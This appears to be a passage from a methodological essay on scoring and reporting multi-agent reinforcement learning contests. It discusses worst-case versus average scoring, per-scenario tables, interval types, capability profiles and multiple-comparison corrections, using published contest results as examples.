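Bayesians object that worst-case scoring ignores what a developer knows about the mix of partners, so it may favour a worse agent. Suppose 1% of partners are free riders and the rest are reciprocators. The earlier agent, which scores 1.0 with reciprocators and 0 with free riders, averages 0.99. A rival that scores 0.6 with both averages only 0.6, but worst-case scoring ranks it higher because its minimum is 0.6 rather than 0.

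This objection is correct when the weights are known and an occasional failure is tolerable. Worst-case scoring is meant for cases where the weights are unknown, or where no average, however high, can justify a failure. Developers often have partial knowledge of the weights. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) considers an adversary that can choose only from a limited set of possible weights.

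In the example, if the share of free riders is between 0 and 10%, the first agent averages at least 0.9 and is clearly better. If the share could be as high as 50%, the first agent's guaranteed average falls to 0.5 and the second agent is better. The two agents tie when the upper limit is 40%.

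## Reporting results scenario by scenario

Readers can check a headline score, or try another scoring rule, only if they have the scores for each scenario. The organisers of the 2023 contest had 1,173 such scores, covering 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues published overall scores for the top 12 teams and charts of those teams' results in each game. The charts show that the top two teams did badly in some games, but not which partners they did badly with.

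### What a full report contains

The most useful thing to report is a table with a row for every scenario and a column for every agent. Readers can use it to calculate the mean, the ranks in each game, and the minimum or lower-tail mean, and to try different weights. If the table also gives the raw returns and the two reference returns for each scenario, readers who distrust a reference return can redo the normalisation.

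Averages by game and by resident or visitor mode make the table easier to read, but the averages by mode can mislead because the mix of games differs between modes. In the contest's public list, Clean Up supplies 5 of the 10 resident scenarios and 4 of the 12 visitor scenarios. Suppose an agent scores 1.5 in every Clean Up scenario and 0.5 everywhere else. Its mean is 1.0 over the resident scenarios and 0.83 over the visitor scenarios, so it looks better as a resident even though it scores the same in both modes within each game. To avoid this, a designer can compare the two modes within each game and then average the differences.

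The report should also describe each agent's worst few scenarios in words, because a developer can act on "fails when three free riders join" but not on "scenario 1: 0.1". The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be lower than the agent's true average in that scenario, so it helps to run fresh episodes in these scenarios before describing them.

Results should include the background players' return alongside the focal return, because an attack on the background players looks like a good result when only the focal return is reported. Trivedi and colleagues charted both returns for each game. Reporting both for each scenario would be even better, since a game's average can combine the returns of bots that do nothing with those of bots whose return depends heavily on the focal agents.

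Finally, studying how returns vary or how players share them requires data from each episode. One row per episode, with the scenario, the random seed and every player's return, is enough, and such files are small. The contest data that Tešić and colleagues reanalysed and released cover 81,600 episodes from 26 entries. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) recorded 11,192 measurements in each of 7,200 games. This took 14 minutes on one graphics card and used 392 MB of disk space.

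### What papers reported in 2026

*MARL-BattleGrounds* is a combat game between two teams of five, and it has an unusually detailed results table. In each of its eight endgame scenarios, the tested team starts in a nearly lost position and has to win within 5 to 10 steps. Hawili and colleagues give the wins, draws and losses of every system over 256 games per scenario. Every system lost all its games in scenarios 5 to 8. In the first four, the results of four trained systems and a random player were:

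| Scenario | Recurrent IPPO | Feedforward IPPO | PQN-VDN | QMIX | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–160–89 | 8–148–100 | 0–256–0 | 0–0–256 | 2–92–162 |
| 2 | 0–0–256 | 1–3–252 | 0–0–256 | 0–0–256 | 0–3–253 |
| 3 | 0–0–256 | 2–1–253 | 0–0–256 | 0–0–256 | 0–0–256 |
| 4 | 0–3–253 | 0–21–235 | 0–0–256 | 0–0–256 | 0–17–239 |

PQN-VDN and QMIX both have a win rate of zero, but in scenario 1 PQN-VDN drew every game and QMIX lost every game. The random player's results show that no system won any scenario significantly more often than random play. Hawili and colleagues had also checked that each position has a winning line of play, so the zeros reflect the systems' failures rather than unwinnable scenarios. Recurrent IPPO leads the benchmark's tournament with an Elo rating of 1,441, but a reader who saw only that rating would not know about these results.

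Papers on zero-shot coordination still lead with averages over partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* gives one mean over 12 unfamiliar partners for each of four kitchen layouts, and one over three bots for its Melting Pot game. But it does break down one result by sorting the partners into four groups according to how often the agent loses sight of them. It finds that the agent's estimates of its partner's state help most in the group hidden most often.

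*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports self-play and cross-play scores separately, using ten training runs of each method. In cross-play, an agent's partners come from other training runs of the same method. In a game where four players have to reach four different goals, the method FCP averaged 987 in self-play and 236 in cross-play, and a single average over both would have hidden how poorly it did in cross-play.

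The cross-play mean can still hide how much scores vary between pairs. The mean could be 236 if all pairs do poorly, or if about a quarter happen to share a convention and score almost perfectly while the rest score zero. Kang and colleagues report the results for each pair of training runs in an appendix, where readers can see the variation.

### Which uncertainty an interval covers

If someone repeats an evaluation, the score can change because the episodes, the trained agents or the scenarios are different. A published interval often covers only one of these:

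| What varies | Question the interval answers |
|---|---|
| Episodes | Would this agent get a similar score if it played the same scenarios again? |
| Training runs | Would the method produce an equally good agent if someone trained it again? |
| Scenarios | Would this agent do as well in other scenarios of the same kind? |

The contest's narrow 95% intervals, which Trivedi and colleagues don't define further, are easiest to explain as intervals over episodes. For an agent tested in $n$ scenarios with $e$ episodes each, the standard error of its mean score is roughly

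$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n e}}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of its true scores between scenarios and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation between episodes of the same scenario. An interval over episodes leaves out the first term.

With 51 scenarios, 80 episodes each and a standard deviation of 0.9 between episodes, an interval that accounts only for variation between episodes is about ±0.03. If the agent's true scores also vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.6, an interval that covers new scenarios is about ±0.17. Ten times as many episodes would reduce the ±0.03 to ±0.01 but barely change the ±0.17, which only more scenarios would substantially reduce.

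Narrow intervals over episodes can therefore show which team won on these 51 scenarios, which is enough to award a prize, but not which team would win on 51 others. Suppose one team leads another by 0.10, with an interval of about 0.06 to 0.14 over episodes. If the gap varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval over scenarios is about −0.04 to 0.24.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the winning entry's score in a given scenario typically differed from its mean across scenarios by about 0.22. If the 51 scenarios were a random sample, this variation alone would give an interval of ±0.06 around the mean, however many episodes the organisers ran.

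An interval over scenarios applies only to new scenarios that resemble the old ones, so it doesn't cover a new type of partner. It doesn't cover new games either, and four games are too few for a useful estimate. The earlier specialist S, with scores of 2.6, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2, has a 95% interval over games of −0.7 to 3.1, while the generalist G has one of 0.86 to 1.04. These intervals can't be taken literally, since organisers don't pick games at random, but they do show that S's mean is a poor guide to its score on a fifth game.

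The contest organisers wanted to compare methods of producing agents, but each entry contained one finished population per game, so the results can't show whether a training method would do as well a second time. (The winning scripts involved no training, so they don't have this problem.) Hawili and colleagues likewise rate one chosen training run per method, and they state that their intervals cover new games between the same trained agents.

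Even the ± sign can mislead, because papers use it for different quantities. Kang and colleagues use it for the standard deviation across training runs, while the paper on predicting a partner's intention uses it for the standard error, which, unlike the standard deviation, shrinks as runs are added. Kang and colleagues' own method scored 957.2 ± 19.3 in cross-play over ten runs, which would be ± 6.1 as a standard error. The paper on partner intention bolds its own method's 25.4 ± 8.9 as the best result in one kitchen, although a competing method scored 24.0 ± 4.3 and the difference of 1.4 is far too small to separate them.

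### Inferring abilities from the table

A developer can see from a table of 51 scenario scores which scenarios an agent fails, but not what those scenarios have in common. Capability profiles are meant to show this by combining the scores with labels for what each scenario requires.

Tešić and colleagues started with the contest's 16 labels for cooperative demands, each marked present or absent in a scenario. They removed three duplicates, then dropped six more because scores weren't lower in scenarios with those demands. This left seven: visiting, reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

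Their model gives each entry an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for every demand $j$, and one base chance $\rho$. For scenario $i$, the model first sets

$$\lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if the scenario makes demand } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

and then multiplies the seven values to predict the score:

$$\Lambda_i = \lambda_{i1} \times \lambda_{i2} \times \cdots \times \lambda_{i7}$$

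The prediction is on a scale from 0 to 1, and actual scores scatter around it. Tešić and colleagues fitted the model to each entry separately to find the abilities and base chance that best explain that entry's scores.

The two entries compared earlier, from the winning team and team 4, have abilities of 0.42 and 0.82 for reciprocity and 0.97 and 0.51 for visiting. Their base chances are 0.84 and 0.81, so the formula predicts these scores:

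| Demands in the scenario | Winning team's entry | Team 4's entry |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Visiting only | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The winning team's entry loses half its predicted score when a scenario demands reciprocity, whereas team 4's entry loses nothing.

The base chance in the table is also easy to misread. Tešić and colleagues describe it as the probability of success when a scenario makes no specific demands, but for such a scenario the formula raises it to the seventh power, so a base chance of 0.84 gives a predicted score of 0.29. Small differences in base chance therefore produce larger differences in predicted score. An entry from team 2 has a base chance of 0.85 and one from team 11 has 0.74, which correspond to predicted scores of 0.33 and 0.125. An ability is best compared with the same entry's base chance. If the ability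 is higher, as visiting is for the winning team, the model predicts a better score when the demand is present.

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leaders probably gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no extra reward, which fits what the organisers saw in the videos. But they acknowledge that the base chance also reflects general competence. An entry that is simply better at moving and collecting things would therefore have a high base chance too.

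Some lower-ranked entries look more cooperative than the winning team's. The winning team's three entries have abilities of 0.41 to 0.42 for reciprocity, while two of team 4's have 0.82 and 0.83. For convention following, the winning team has 0.44 to 0.61 and team 6 has 0.73, but teams 7 and 8, which also ranked below the winner, have only 0.41 and 0.38.

### How far to trust a profile

Selecting demands by their correlation with the score is the most serious weakness. If analysts keep only the labels that correlate with low scores, they will find that entries do worse when those demands are present. Comparisons between entries are more informative than that overall pattern. The selection is also unreliable, because with 51 scenarios the standard error of a correlation is about 0.14, and a weak negative correlation could easily have been positive in another sample. Choosing the labels on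 one set of scenarios and fitting the model on another would be safer.

Several demands appear in only a few scenarios. The 94% interval for the winning team's entry on forgiveness runs from 0.65 to 0.97. The entries barely differ on forgiveness, teaching or time pressure, though the contest may have had too few scenarios to detect real differences.

The narrow intervals understate the uncertainty for most purposes. Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores in blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 blocks per scenario and 816 data points per entry. The model treats these data points as independent, although all 16 blocks from a scenario share the same partners and labels. Entries with 20 episodes per scenario have a quarter of the data points, and their intervals are about twice as wide, even though they faced the same 51 scenarios. Like the intervals around the contest scores, these intervals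 therefore mainly reflect the number of episodes.

The test of the model's predictions has a similar limit. The training set had 653 of the 816 data points. Because 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had blocks in both the training and the test set. If the split was random, nearly all scenarios did. Good predictions would then show that the model can predict further episodes of familiar scenarios, but not that it can predict results in new ones.

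The model fit some entries poorly. Tešić and colleagues show profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variance in test scores, and for two low-scoring entries it predicted scores no better than the entry's own mean.

An earlier profile model by Trivedi and colleagues gives a better idea of performance in new scenarios. It used the four games and four labels (resident, visitor, defence and flexibility), and each test held out about five whole scenarios. They compared its mean squared errors with those of the plain mean and of XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees but gives no ability profile:

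| Entry | Plain mean | Profile model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 (winner) | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Team 2 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Team 6 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Team 11 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Average as printed | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Average of the eight printed rows | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

The printed average for the plain mean doesn't match its rows. With the correct average, the profile model reduces the average error by about half rather than 40%.

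The profile reduces the error for the winning team's entry by a third. It doesn't help with team 6, whose scores were fairly even, but it reduces the error for team 11 by 90%. A profile is thus most useful for specialists, for whom the mean is least informative. XGBoost did better throughout, but it had the advantage of learning from all eight entries at once, while the profile model used only one at a time.

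The same team 11 entry was one of the two for which Tešić and colleagues' model did no better than the mean, although one chart's caption names another of the team's entries. The model included seven cooperative demands but no information about the game. Team 11's uneven results may therefore have had more to do with the game than with the social abilities the entry lacked. Tešić and colleagues list the lack of game information as a limitation, and it applies to the other profiles too. If most scenarios with a given demand come from one game, a low ability estimate may just mean that the entry is bad at that game.

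### Labels fixed in advance

The Concordia Contest organisers avoided one of these problems by labelling their games before anyone competed. Smith and colleagues found that five of the eight labels each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

These effects are hard to separate from other differences between the games. In Smith and colleagues' list of labels by game, every game except haggling has the persuasion label, so a negative effect of persuasion could also mean that haggling was easier for some other reason. Only the pub game has the labels for coordination, hidden information and social networks. Results from five games can't separate the effects of eight labels unless the model makes further assumptions. To measure the effect of persuasion, a designer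 would need versions of the same game with and without it.

For their ability profiles, Smith and colleagues again kept only the labels that went with lower scores, which loses some of the benefit of fixing the labels early. They did add the game and the resident or visitor mode to the model. In these profiles, the lowest-scoring agents stood out as weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The model predicted about as well as a simple linear regression, and for some agents no model predicted better than a constant guess.

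Profiles are a good source of ideas about what to fix or test next, but estimated abilities shouldn't decide who wins a prize. A designer who suspects that an agent can't handle reciprocity should test it on new scenarios that differ only in whether they require reciprocity.

### The cost of a long table

The more rows a table has, the easier it is for an author to find a flattering one. Suppose two agents are equally good in all 51 scenarios. If a researcher tests each scenario at the usual 5% level, there is a 73% chance that at least one test will show the first agent significantly ahead. Comparing every pair of the 23 contest teams in every scenario would take 12,903 tests, and about 645 would be significant if all the teams were equally good.

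Hawili and colleagues handled multiple comparisons well. They tested whether each of 138 measures of teamwork rose or fell with the ratings of nine systems. Chance alone would produce about seven p-values below 0.05. Holm's method, a standard correction, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/138, or about 0.0004, and relaxes the limit slightly for each larger p-value in turn. Only one trend remained significant after correction. The finding that stronger teams die less often (p = 0.008) did not, and Hawili and colleagues label it and the other trends as exploratory.

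A long table may also show no clear winner, which can be an accurate result. In the Concordia Contest, for example, only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. If a contest needs a winner, the headline rule decides it, and the table is supporting evidence. Authors who highlight particular scenarios should say whether they chose them before or after seeing the results.

Another drawback of publishing all the scenarios is that later teams can tune their agents to them. Trivedi and colleagues planned to release all the held-out scenarios, which helps researchers check the results but means the next contest needs new ones.

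### A template

The table below shows one agent's results, using invented numbers for 51 scenarios with 80 episodes per scenario. The full report would repeat the table for every agent and add a row for every scenario. The notes should include the headline rule, the weights, the reference returns and where to find the episode data. The training-runs column stays empty for a single finished entry. The last column counts the scenarios in which the background players earned clearly less than they did alongside a fixed reference agent.

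| Result | Score | 95% interval over episodes | 95% interval over scenarios | Lowest and highest of five training runs | Background players worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: mean of four games | 0.85 | ±0.03 | ±0.17 | 0.66 to 0.97 | 18 of 51 |
| Clean Up | 0.70 | ±0.05 | ±0.3 | 0.35 to 0.92 | 3 of 15 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 0.90 | ±0.06 | ±0.4 | 0.78 to 1.01 | 1 of 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.60 | ±0.05 | ±0.3 | 0.52 to 0.69 | 4 of 13 |
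| Territory | 1.20 | ±0.05 | ±0.3 | 0.94 to 1.38 | 10 of 13 |
| Visitor scenarios, averaged by game | 0.95 | ±0.04 | ±0.2 | 0.75 to 1.08 | 12 of 27 |
| Resident scenarios, averaged by game | 0.75 | ±0.04 | ±0.2 | 0.54 to 0.88 | 6 of 24 |
| Worst scenario: Clean Up with three free riders | 0.10 | ±0.2 | – | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0 of 1 |
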